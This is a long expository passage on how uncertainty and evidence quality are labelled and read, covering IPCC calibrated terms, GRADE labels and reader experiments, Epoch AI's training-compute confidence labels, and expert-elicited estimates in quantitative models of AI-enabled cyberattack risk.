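Some chapter teams wrote their text first and added the uncertainty terms once they knew which findings would go into the summary. One author's coordinator had encouraged the team to end each section with a sentence containing such a term. Authors were also supposed to avoid using "likely" in its everyday sense, but at least one chapter used it that way. They blamed these problems mainly on time pressure, since most write IPCC reports on top of their normal jobs. A label added at the last minute may still be right, but its traceable account is then a justification written afterwards.

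The 14 interviewees were those who replied to requests sent to officials and to authors from four chapters, and only two had worked on a Working Group I report. Their answers are good evidence that several interpretations exist, but not of how common each is among IPCC authors. No one seems to have tested whether separate author teams would choose the same label for the same evidence, as Weidema did with scorers of life-cycle data.

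Governments influence the labels too. *Uncertainty* describes how Saudi delegates repeatedly challenged words outside the calibrated vocabulary at the 2021 meeting that approved the Sixth Assessment's physical science summary. They objected to "unequivocally" and preferred "main" to "dominant". German delegates asked why the authors had called it "virtually certain", and not a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean. The authors answered that natural variability can be high in the near term. The chapter suggests that authors now use more confidence terms partly to prepare for such questions. This is plausible, though the interviewees said that approval meetings seldom spent time on particular uncertainty terms.

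*Uncertainty* also argues that calibrated language favours knowledge that is easy to grade. If key findings need a label, a detailed study of how one community copes with drought is less likely to produce a key finding. This matters most for questions about human behaviour, where such studies may be the best evidence.

### Likelihood with less than high confidence

The note's rule for situations E and F seems clear: authors should give a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. But its writers later allowed exceptions, as long as the authors state the lower confidence openly. The Fifth Assessment's findings on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, include one:

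- It is "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5 °C (high confidence).
- It is "extremely unlikely" to be less than 1 °C (high confidence).
- It is "very unlikely" to be greater than 6 °C (medium confidence).

In a 2017 analysis of the framework, the philosopher Wüthrich found two interpretations of how confidence and likelihood relate. On the first, both express how far authors trust a finding, and authors use likelihood when they have numbers and confidence when they don't. An author who doubts a model would then weaken the likelihood, for example from "very likely" to "likely". On the second, which Wüthrich thinks is more common, likelihood is the probability that an analysis produced, and confidence is the authors' judgement of that analysis. An author who doubts the model would then keep "very likely" and add "medium confidence".

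Under the first practice, a reader can't tell how well founded a probability is, because "likely" could mean that a good model gave 70%, or that a poor model gave 95% and the authors marked it down. Only the second practice distinguishes these cases, and most of the interviewed authors described it. One instead considered "very confident" and "very likely" to express similar levels of trust.

The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn object to separating confidence from likelihood. Many statisticians define a probability as a person's degree of belief. By that definition, authors who say how strongly they believe a finding have given a probability, even if the IPCC calls it confidence.

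The usual reply comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who distinguished a probability from the weight of evidence behind it. You can be right to give two coins even odds while knowing far more about one of them. Similarly, the range for climate sensitivity was the same in 2013 as in 1979, although the evidence had grown. The philosopher of science Eric Winsberg treats confidence as a second-order claim about how resilient the probability is. This captures Keynes's point but brings back a probability about a probability, which Costanza and colleagues found hard to interpret when they designed their own grades.

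Even if one accepts the distinction, the three findings on climate sensitivity seem to conflict. If there is at least a 66% chance that the value is between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, there is at most about a one in three chance that it is above 6 °C. This follows by subtraction, so it should have the same high confidence as the finding it comes from. Yet the Fifth Assessment gives its statement about values above 6 °C only medium confidence, so it is unclear whether confidence about that part of the range is high or medium.

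A 2018 proposal resolves this by attaching confidence to the probability range instead of the outcome. IPCC authors could then say with medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6 °C is below one in ten, and with high confidence that it is below one in three. Both statements can be true because a vaguer claim about the probability needs less evidence, just as a vaguer claim about rainfall does.

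To make this exact, the proposal represents the authors' views as nested sets of probability distributions. A small set contains the distributions they consider best supported, all of which give values above 6 °C a chance of less than 10%. A larger set, for high confidence, adds some less favoured distributions, which may give those values a chance of up to 33%. Findings are consistent if a single arrangement of nested sets can produce them all. A planner could use the 10% for an ordinary decision and the 33% when underestimating the warming would be disastrous.

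This works well as long as authors can say how much a wider range raises their confidence. For a quantity that nobody understands, the range may have to run from 0 to 100% before confidence is high, and the statement then contains no information. Authors would also have more to check, in a process that already leaves them short of time. The IPCC would have to change the order of its steps too, because the 2010 note's procedure, as its writers explain it, settles confidence before likelihood.

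Mach and colleagues proposed simpler changes in 2017. They would abolish the confidence scale and reduce evidence and agreement to five levels of "scientific understanding". Where authors have a probability, they would usually publish the likelihood alone. This would be easier to read, and most readers probably don't combine two scales correctly. But two policies could then rest on findings with the same likelihood, one backed by decades of research and the other by a few papers, and the summary would not show which finding had more support. The chapters could still include that detail, but fewer people read them.

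Another option is to enforce the rule in E and F without exceptions. Authors with less than high confidence in a model would then give a confidence level and no probability. A chapter in the 2019 ocean report did this for its glacier projections. The results were consistent and could have been turned into probabilities, but the models were relatively simple, so the chapter gave "medium confidence" instead. It acknowledges that it did not do this consistently. An author from the same generation of reports thought that combining the scales would be "mostly confusing" for writers and readers.

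The strict rule is probably the safest for someone worried about guesses passing as measurements, because a percentage attracts trust that its source may not deserve. But it withholds useful numbers at the extremes, where the evidence is usually weakest and the stakes highest. For climate sensitivity, it would have removed the statement that warming above 6 °C had at most a one in ten chance, and a planner would have had to make up a number instead.

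## What readers do with labels of evidence quality

The arguments over how the IPCC should combine its scales depend partly on how people read those scales. Psychologists have studied this in randomised experiments, mostly on members of the public, by showing different groups the same number with different labels.

### Two trials on eye protection

In June 2020 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a graphic about three ways to avoid catching or passing on COVID-19. It labelled the certainty of the evidence "low" for eye protection and face masks and "moderate" for physical distancing. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, used the part about eye protection to find out how such a label affects readers. They chose eye protection because Americans were already arguing about masks and distancing.

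The labels come from GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that medical reviewers and guideline writers use to rate the evidence for an estimate. It has four levels, which *Effectiveness of vestibular rehabilitation on postural balance in Parkinson’s disease*, a review of trials, defines roughly like this:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | Reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate |
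| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but may be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different |

In GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and reviewers then look for reasons to lower the rating. The *Brazilian guidelines for the pharmacological treatment of pulmonary embolism* list five: risk of bias in the studies, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, results that disagree, imprecise results, and signs that some results went unpublished. Each can lower the rating by one or two levels. Reviewers can also raise a rating, for example when larger doses have larger effects. Because imprecision can lower the rating, a GRADE label combines some of a number's spread with the quality of its support, while NUSAP records the two separately.

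Schneider and colleagues ran their first trial in September 2020 with 949 American adults from an online panel, matched to the national population by age and gender. All saw a graphic showing a 16% chance of infection or transmission without eye protection and 5.5% with it. Some saw the quality of the evidence labelled "high" and others saw it labelled "low". They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the information, how effective they thought eye protection was and how likely they were to wear it in busy public places. The second trial, in October, had 1,191 participants and included a group who saw no label.

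| Average rating | "Low" | No label | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: trust in the information | 4.11 | – | 4.74 |
| First trial: effectiveness | 4.16 | – | 4.64 |
| First trial: likelihood of wearing it | 3.47 | – | 3.85 |
| Second trial: trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Second trial: effectiveness | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Second trial: likelihood of wearing it | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

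Psychologists usually express such differences in standard deviations, a measure called *d*. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the first trial, *d* was 0.39 for trust, 0.27 for effectiveness and 0.18 for the likelihood of wearing eye protection. A *d* of 0.39 means that if you picked one reader from each group at random, the one who saw "high" would give the higher rating about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. In the second trial, the label again changed trust and perceived effectiveness but had no clear effect on what people said they would wear.

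The readers who saw no label trusted the information more than those who saw "low" (*d* = 0.25) and thought eye protection more effective (*d* = 0.19). Their ratings were slightly below those of the "high" group, but that difference could have been due to chance. Schneider and colleagues conclude that without a label, people responded to the evidence as if it were of high quality. This is a little stronger than the data support, since the unlabelled group's averages for trust and effectiveness lie about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". Readers may instead have assumed that the evidence was of ordinary quality and reacted more strongly to "low" than to "high". Either way, readers trust a weakly supported number more when it is published without a "low" label.

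The "low" label also led people to think eye protection works less well. Under GRADE, "low" means that the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, in either direction. Guessing that the effect is smaller is sensible if weak studies tend to exaggerate benefits, but it would be a mistake for a number that is as likely to be too low as too high. A planner who built a lower flood wall because the flood estimate was labelled "low quality" would have misunderstood the label.

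Schneider and colleagues also compared the phrases "quality of evidence" and "certainty of evidence", both of which GRADE has used. The wording did not affect trust, perceived effectiveness or intentions, though readers found "quality" slightly easier to understand. In the first trial, people who were better with numbers reacted more strongly to the labels.

The trials covered one health measure and an online sample from one country, and the labels came without reasons. The trials also measured what people intended to wear, which is a poor substitute for observing what they wear. The results still create a dilemma for health officials. Eye protection is cheap and fairly harmless, so advising it on weak evidence can be reasonable, but an honest label may persuade some people not to bother. Schneider and colleagues suggest explaining alongside the label why the advice still makes sense, and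 they call for experiments on whether this works.

### Labels and decisions

The same research group had already tried labels in Britain that spring and summer, in three studies published in 2022. All 6,489 participants read an estimate of the share of people testing positive for COVID-19 who would die. They rated how much they trusted the figure, how likely they were to base their own COVID-19 decisions on it, and how far the government should base its decisions on it.

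In the first study, in April 2020, 1,942 people read that an estimated 8 in every 100 would die. Two groups also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, one because experts disagreed and the other because data were lacking. Both groups trusted the figure less than people who read only the figure, and were less willing to see decisions based on it. The reason given made no difference.

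The second study, in May, had 2,155 participants. Some read that the evidence was fairly certain, either because experts agreed or because there was plenty of data. Neither statement made people more willing to use the figure, and only the one about expert agreement raised trust, slightly. Others read that the quality of the evidence "could be high or could be low", which lowered both their trust and their willingness to use the figure.

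The July study compared these labels in 2,392 participants. A bare "low" reduced both trust and intended use compared with no label. "Low" with a reason also reduced average trust and intended use, but not by enough to rule out chance. Saying that the quality could be high or low reduced intended use about as much as "low" did, though evidence that might be good is a better basis for a decision than evidence known to be poor. Across the three studies, low or ambiguous labels had small to medium effects compared with no label (*d* between 0.19 and 0.36).

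Including the second eye protection trial, the group compared a label of high-quality evidence with no label five times. Only one comparison showed a clear difference in trust, which supports the idea that readers give unlabelled numbers the benefit of the doubt. The researchers point out that this may depend on what readers are used to. The participants had no reason to expect a quality label and did not know who had produced the figure. Where every number normally carries a label, a missing one might make readers suspicious.

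The reasons given for the grades had no detectable effect in any of the studies. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes readers will use a traceable account to understand a grade, but each reason was only a clause long, and a national death rate may have seemed remote to participants. People deciding on their own treatment might pay more attention. The studies show that a "low" label makes people less willing to rely on a number, as intended. They did not test whether participants used the number better, and nobody made a real decision that could turn out well or badly.

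### Error ranges and vague caveats

Authors who publish a doubtful number give a range more often than a quality label. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested ranges in four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the number of unemployed people, 1,484,000. Another gave a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third had a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

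The range barely lowered trust in the number, from an average of 4.52 out of 7 for the bare figure to 4.31. The vague sentence lowered it to 3.51. It also reduced trust in the people who wrote the report from 4.55 to 4.19, while the range did not. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, later repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Each participant read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care, accompanied by a range of 10% to 34%, a vague sentence or neither.

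The table gives the effect of each kind of doubt, in standard deviations, compared with showing the number alone. The figures for van der Bles and colleagues combine their four experiments.

| What readers saw beside the number | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| "Low quality" label (Schneider and colleagues, second trial) | −0.25 | Not a main measure |
| Range (van der Bles and colleagues) | −0.15 | No clear change |
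| Vague sentence (van der Bles and colleagues) | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Range (Kerr and colleagues) | −0.11 | No clear change |
| Vague sentence (Kerr and colleagues) | −0.19 | −0.09 |

Ranges slightly reduced trust in the number and did not change trust in its source, while vague sentences reduced both. A quality label reduced trust in the number more than a range did, but the rows come from different topics and countries. None of these experiments compared a label with a range on the same figure or tested the two together, as in an IPCC entry like "108 to 132 (low confidence)".

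Communicators tend to welcome the finding about ranges because it means they can be open about uncertainty without losing their audience. But if a range hardly changes trust, readers will probably trust the hydrologist's guessed "120 ± 12" about as much as a bare "120", and they may trust both too much.

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, and changed the vague sentence to say "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. Neither change clearly affected how uncertain people thought the figure was. Most readers probably didn't know how wide a range for unemployment normally is, so they couldn't tell whether 140,000 people was a lot. Many of them may therefore not see a number as less certain when its range is widened, which is the usual remedy for weak support.

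Single words had even less effect. People thought "an estimated 116,000" was no less certain than "116,000". In the fourth experiment, on migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less but reacted to the expressions of uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

Van der Bles and colleagues then tested a numerical range on the BBC News website. On 15 October 2019, visitors saw one of three versions of an article about a rise in unemployment to 3.9%. One gave the figure alone, one called it "an estimated 3.9%" and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain (*d* = 0.19), but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. The readers were volunteers who already had a high opinion of official statisticians, so the result might not hold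 for a less trusting audience.

The numbers in these experiments mostly described the present, and people might be more tolerant of uncertainty in a forecast. Kerr and colleagues tested this on 2,309 people in the UK in May 2020, using either the average number of deaths per day in the past week (555, range 439 to 698) or a forecast for the coming week (591, range 371 to 1,081). People thought the forecast was less certain than the current figure when they saw it alone or with its range, but they trusted it just as much. Adding a vague sentence reduced trust in both numbers, while adding a range did not. Because the researchers used real statistics, the forecast also had a much wider range, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of forecasting.

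Earlier findings about ranges were more mixed. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes research on environmental health risks in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as the opposite. An average effect near zero could hide groups with opposite reactions.

The downside of openness also depends on the alternative. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, British participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one, which covered benefits, risks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. For COVID-19 vaccines, the two groups rated their messages equally trustworthy and were equally willing to be vaccinated. For nuclear power, compared with readers of the persuasive message, readers of the balanced one rated their message more trustworthy but supported nuclear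 power less. People who had started out neutral or opposed consistently trusted the balanced message more. The messages differed in several ways, so this experiment can't show how much the quality label contributed.

### How readers interpret "very likely"

The IPCC defines its likelihood terms, so researchers can check whether readers understand them correctly. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and gave them 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants estimated the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the wording.

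One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button. For two more groups, the sentences themselves contained a numerical range beside each term, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one within it. The table gives the median best estimates, with the first two groups combined and the last two combined:

| Term | IPCC meaning | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
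|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the extreme terms as closer to the middle of the probability scale. When the terms appeared without numbers, readers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". When participants read that it was "very likely" that recent temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere were higher than in any other 50-year period of the past 500 years, a quarter of them took this to mean a probability below 70%.

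The table of definitions did not help much. With it, 6% of participants gave a range for "very likely" entirely within the IPCC's definition, compared with 3% without it. In a later online survey by Budescu and colleagues, people clicked on the link to the definitions only about one time in eight. Printing the numbers in the sentence was more effective. It cut the proportion of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%, but many readers still gave a probability that contradicted the sentence.

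Some of the trouble with the negative terms may have come from the wording of the test sentences. To get enough examples, Budescu and colleagues had reversed several of the IPCC's statements, so that participants read, for instance, that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent. But the IPCC's own use of negative terms may cause problems too. It recommends words like "unlikely" for low-probability outcomes. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues criticise this practice in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) and contrast these words with positive phrases such as "a small probability".

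When the sentence gave a narrow range for "very likely", participants took the intended range to be about half as wide as when it gave the IPCC's full range. Doubling a range made no difference in the unemployment experiment, but the tasks were different. Budescu's participants were repeating numbers they had just read, and anyone can see that 5 points is a narrow range on a fixed scale from 0 to 100%. The unemployment experiment asked people to judge how uncertain a figure was without giving them anything to compare it with.

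A larger study, published in 2014, had 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, it had more than 11,000 volunteers, most of whom took "very likely" to mean around 70%. FERN's news summary, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, reports that 27% of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when they saw the numbers. For the most extreme terms, seeing the numbers doubled the rate of correct interpretations.

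Misreadings can depend on the reader as well as the vocabulary. A survey of a US national sample found that interpretations varied with ideology and views on climate change, although adding numbers helped regardless of those views. The smaller 2009 study had found no such consistent pattern.

These experiments tested the likelihood scale, not the confidence scale. Authors can print "90–100%" after "very likely", but "medium confidence" has no corresponding number. The best substitute is probably a few words describing the evidence, though the British studies suggest these may not help much.

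### Policymakers, mixed labels and news reports

The participants in all these experiments were members of the public, so none tested how policymakers respond to labels. Medicine provides indirect evidence. Schneider and colleagues mention research showing that expert panels writing clinical guidelines are more likely to make strong recommendations when the evidence is high-quality. These panels have training and a procedure for using the grades, unlike a minister reading a two-page summary.

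More recent work on policymakers is mainly about how to prepare evidence for them. *Research evidence communication for policy-makers*, a literature review, looked for frameworks and tools, and for what helps or hinders communication, including policymakers' needs and preferences. The *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool* is a checklist for judging papers with policy recommendations. Its questions include whether the authors reported the limitations of their findings and whether they avoided emotive language. Such work can show what policymakers ask for and whether papers supply it, but not whether a "low" label would change a decision.

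The second gap concerns texts that mix well-supported numbers with poorly supported ones, such as an AI scenario's table of parameters. Medical reviews often print different grades together. *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, a review of tools that help cancer patients choose treatments, rates the evidence as low for patients' knowledge and moderate for the other two outcomes. Yet its table records serious inconsistency between studies, and no other problem, for all three. GRADE allows reviewers to take off two levels for one problem, so the lower grade may be justified, but the table does not give the reason for it.

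None of the experiments on quality labels tested whether readers tell such grades apart when they appear together. The original *Lancet* graphic had both "low" and "moderate" labels, but participants in the trials saw only the part about eye protection. The BBC article came closer, because it contained several figures and only the unemployment rate had a range. The survey asked only about that figure, though, so it can't show whether the range changed readers' trust in the others. A "low" beside one number might usefully make readers compare it with the rest, but it might also lead them to conclude that every unlabelled number is sound.

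Budescu's participants did see several different terms, although these described likelihood. Without printed numbers, 64% reversed the order of at least two terms, for example by giving "likely" a higher probability than "very likely". With printed numbers, 50% did. They saw one sentence at a time and could not go back, which made the task harder than reading a table. Even so, the result suggests that authors shouldn't rely on readers to notice a one-level difference between labels.

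The third gap is what happens to a label when someone else reports the finding. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research showing that journalists find scientific uncertainty hard to communicate and regularly ignore it. The BBC usually reported the unemployment rate without a range, and the range appeared in the experiment only because the researchers had arranged it. The readers' reactions suggest that editors could print ranges more often without losing trust. But none of these experiments followed a label from a report into the articles about it. Researchers could study this without recruiting readers, by collecting news stories about findings that the IPCC published with low or medium confidence and counting how many mention the label.

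## Quality labels already used in AI data and risk estimates

Some of the numbers used in AI scenarios already carry quality labels. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, keeps a public database of more than 3,500 machine learning models, the oldest from 1950. One of its most widely used columns is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers often don't publish this figure, so Epoch AI estimates it and labels each record "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative".

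### Three labels defined as ranges

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the database's documentation that covers estimates, defines each label as a 90% range:

| Label | 90% range | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A third of the value to 3 times the value | The developer published it, or Epoch AI calculated it with only minor assumptions |
| Likely | A tenth to 10 times | A calculation that lacks a detail with a larger effect |
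| Speculative | 1/31 to 31 times | Mostly credible guesses at details the developer did not publish |

The limits are 10^0.5, 10^1 and 10^1.5, which is where the 31 comes from. The top of a speculative range is nearly 1,000 times the bottom.

The definition in terms of 90% ranges dates from June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The labels still sound like grades of support, and they could confuse readers used to the IPCC's scales, where "likely" expresses a probability. In the database, "Likely" refers to a range of error and ranks below "Confident".

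The database's main page describes "Confident" records as accurate within a factor of 3, but omits the 90% that is part of the definition in the documentation. Under that definition, up to one record in ten could be further off.

### How a record gets its label

ImageGPT is an image-generating model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI wrote that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work for a single V100, a type of Nvidia chip. Epoch AI turned this into training compute:

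2,500 days × 86,400 seconds a day × 125 trillion operations a second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

The 0.3 is utilisation, the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. OpenAI did not report it, but large training runs typically reach 0.3 to 0.5. Using 0.5 would make the result 1.7 times higher, well within a factor of 3. Epoch AI's rules therefore allow an estimate with a guessed utilisation to be labelled "Confident".

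The 125 trillion depends on a second assumption. A V100 reaches that speed only with 16-bit numbers and the chip's specialised circuits, called tensor cores. OpenAI did not report the number format, and Epoch AI assumed 16 bits because a major company was training the model in 2020. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100, and its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the tensor cores. Epoch AI thinks the missing details could change its estimate by a factor of 4, so it rates MedBERT "Likely". By the same reasoning, ImageGPT merits its "Confident" rating only if Epoch AI is right that a large company would have used 16-bit numbers.

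Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports to estimate the hardware and length of training for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. It rates the estimate "Speculative".

To choose a label, someone considers what the developer published, what is missing and how much the missing details could matter. Experts do something similar when they score a pedigree, but here the result is the width of an uncertainty range. For MedBERT, the width can be calculated, because the possible number formats are known and each implies a different speed. For GPT-4, it is closer to a convention, because nobody can calculate how wrong a secondhand report might be. Estimates of this kind typically get the factor of 31 whether the reports behind them are good or poor.

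The rules also depend on developers reporting accurately. A directly reported figure is rated "Confident" because there is little room for error in copying it, so a figure that a company got wrong or misstated would still get the narrowest range.

*Estimation* reports no test of whether nine in ten true values fall inside the ranges. Epoch AI did test a different column, the number format, which a language model fills in automatically, and found an error rate of 4% on 192 models. It could check the labels in a similar way whenever a developer publishes a figure that Epoch AI had previously estimated.

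Each record has one label, which describes the most uncertain of three quantities: training compute, the number of parameters (here, the adjustable values inside the AI model) and the size of the training dataset. This is the weakest-input rule again, with similar side effects. A parameter count that the developer published exactly can be labelled "Speculative" because the compute figure beside it is a guess. Blank entries don't count, so deleting a doubtful figure could improve the label on the others.

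### Two records in NUSAP form

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The paper gives enough detail for Epoch AI to count the operations used in training instead of estimating them from chip time. Epoch AI added up the operations in each layer and got 3.1 × 10⁸ for each token (a word or piece of a word). It multiplied this by 3, because learning from a token takes about twice as much work as processing it, and then by 25,000 tokens a step and 300,000 steps, for a total of 7.0 × 10¹⁸ operations. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require guessing how fully the chips were used.

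Here are the two estimates in NUSAP form, with illustrative pedigree scores for proxy, empirical basis, theoretical understanding, method and validation. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, and F3 means a factor of 3 either way:

- Transformer: 7 × 10¹⁸ : FLOP : F3 : High : (4, 2, 4, 4, 3)
- ImageGPT: 8 × 10²¹ : FLOP : F3 : High : (4, 1, 4, 3, 0)

The numerals have one fewer digit to match the spread. The assessment applies only to deciding whether a model exceeds 10²³ operations, which is Epoch AI's cut-off for "large-scale" models and a threshold in some regulatory frameworks. Even if the estimate for ImageGPT were ten times too low, the model would still fall below that threshold.

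The spread and the assessment are the same for both models, but the pedigrees differ. The transformer scores 2 for empirical basis because Epoch AI derived the figure from published details, while ImageGPT scores 1 because two of its factors are educated guesses. The transformer also scores 3 for validation because counting its parameters layer by layer gives 210 million, close to the 213 million that the paper reports. This checks a closely related quantity, and the worked example for ImageGPT has no equivalent check. Another scorer might well differ by a point on some of these scores.

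The estimate for GPT-4 would have a spread of F31 and lower scores for empirical basis and method. As with the ungauged river, though, high scores for proxy and theory would make the estimate look stronger than it is.

### The method field, question marks and trend lines

Epoch AI's database has a separate field called "Training compute estimation method", and each record includes notes with supporting evidence and context. Together, they describe an estimate's pedigree in words rather than scores, and for at least one purpose they are more useful than the label.

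When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its compute from test results. It uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), then finds the compute at which the curve matches the new model's scores. If a researcher later used the database to study how benchmark scores improve with compute, the new model would fit the pattern well because Epoch AI used that pattern to estimate its compute. Epoch AI therefore tells users to filter out such estimates by method before doing this kind of analysis. Users can't rely on the confidence label for this, because an estimate from benchmarks could be quite accurate and still be useless as evidence of how scores improve with compute.

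Epoch AI puts a small question mark on speculative points in its charts to warn users not to treat them as very precise. In explaining the icon, it mentions leaked sources, partial information about hardware, reported benchmark scores, and developers who say only that training took "months". These mostly describe where the numbers came from, but a reader who sees only the icon learns just that a point is imprecise. "Likely" points have no icon, so a value that could be off by a factor of 10 looks the same as one the developer published.

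Neither the main page nor *Estimation* gives a rule for excluding speculative points from trend lines or giving them less weight. An ordinary fit weights every point equally. Because the labels are ranges, an analyst could do better by weighting each point by the inverse square of its error. On these charts' logarithmic scale, a speculative range is three times as wide as a confident one, so a speculative point would get one ninth the weight of a confident one. That would be too little if, as seems likely, most of the scatter comes from real differences between models released in the same year.

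Errors in random directions tend to cancel out when there are many points, so equal weights may do little harm. An error that several estimates share is more dangerous. Suppose compute really grew from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ operations in eight years, or 3.2 times a year. If the estimates for the latest models all relied on the same mistaken assumption and were ten times too high, growth would appear to be 4.2 times a year. Down-weighting those points would reduce this error, but to remove it, someone would have to read the notes and notice the shared assumption.

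### Expert guesses in models of AI misuse

Epoch AI's estimates concern facts that somebody at the company knows, but estimates of harm from AI often need inputs that nobody has measured. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes a way of getting these inputs from experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of cyberattack. Murray, Barrett and their colleagues on the first paper all worked at SaferAI, an AI risk research organisation, and they wrote the second with twelve others, most of them from other organisations.

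Their models calculate the expected yearly damage from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, each attacker's yearly attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The researchers first estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Then they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability, described by the hardest benchmark task it can reliably solve.

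For each combination of factor and task, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. The expert also states how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two limits. The experts write down their reasons, discuss the results as a group and revise their numbers. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers and draw from these distributions many times to get a distribution for the total damage.

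In NUSAP terms, the best guess is the numeral and the limits are the spread. The stated confidence shows how to interpret the spread, as "90%" does for Epoch AI's ranges, but not what supports the guess. An expert who has investigated dozens of attacks and one who is reasoning from a few news stories can give the same answer, with the same effect on the result. Their written reasons might reveal the difference, but nobody grades them and the calculation doesn't use them.

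Murray and colleagues do attach plain caveats to some of their estimates for the world without AI. These are for a ransomware attack on a small company:

| Step in the attack | Low (5%) | Best guess | High (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the company's computers | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Gathering files worth stealing | 75% | 90% | 95% |

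Each of the three comes with a warning, shown in the paper's table, that the source material or data is weak. But the same warning accompanies one range 70 points wide and another only 20 points wide. Only the ranges enter the calculation, so the damage figure would be the same without the warnings.

The researchers used these estimates to test their review process. They replaced three of a scenario's twelve probabilities with false ones, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert with a warning that it might contain falsified values. The false best guess for running malicious code was 85%. The expert thought it too high and suggested about 60%, closer to the original 50%. He also objected to the other two false values.

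The test is encouraging, though it involved only one expert, who knew what to look for. The rewritten reasons are just as informative. The original entry for running malicious code supports its estimate of 50% with a figure that 6% of one security company's alerts concerned suspicious scripts. The false entry cites the same 6% as a sign that such scripts are hard to detect, to support 85%. A statistic that can be used to support both numbers is weak evidence for either. A low score for empirical basis would show this weakness, whereas the false entry's range of 60% to 95% makes it look more precise than the original.

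### When the range has to stand for quality

Good data on cyberattacks is scarce because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. Murray and colleagues write that they use ranges partly to capture doubts about the quality of the data. Their approach resembles that of life-cycle analysts, but it has no table of error factors, so each person decides how much to widen a range.

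The researchers' own results suggest that experts differ in how they set the width of their ranges. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, each giving about 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario. The researchers then checked whether the experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match in ranking, varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged 0.38. One expert's wide range may therefore be a sign of doubt, while the width of another's has little to do with what the others think. The researchers point out that the correlation measures consistency with the group, not accuracy, since all nine could be wrong.

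Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

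In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states, the best AI systems of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. The researchers give two reasons. The simulated experts thought current AI tools might get in the attackers' way. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those estimated for the world without AI, which is a difference in the form of the estimates rather than a claim about the world.

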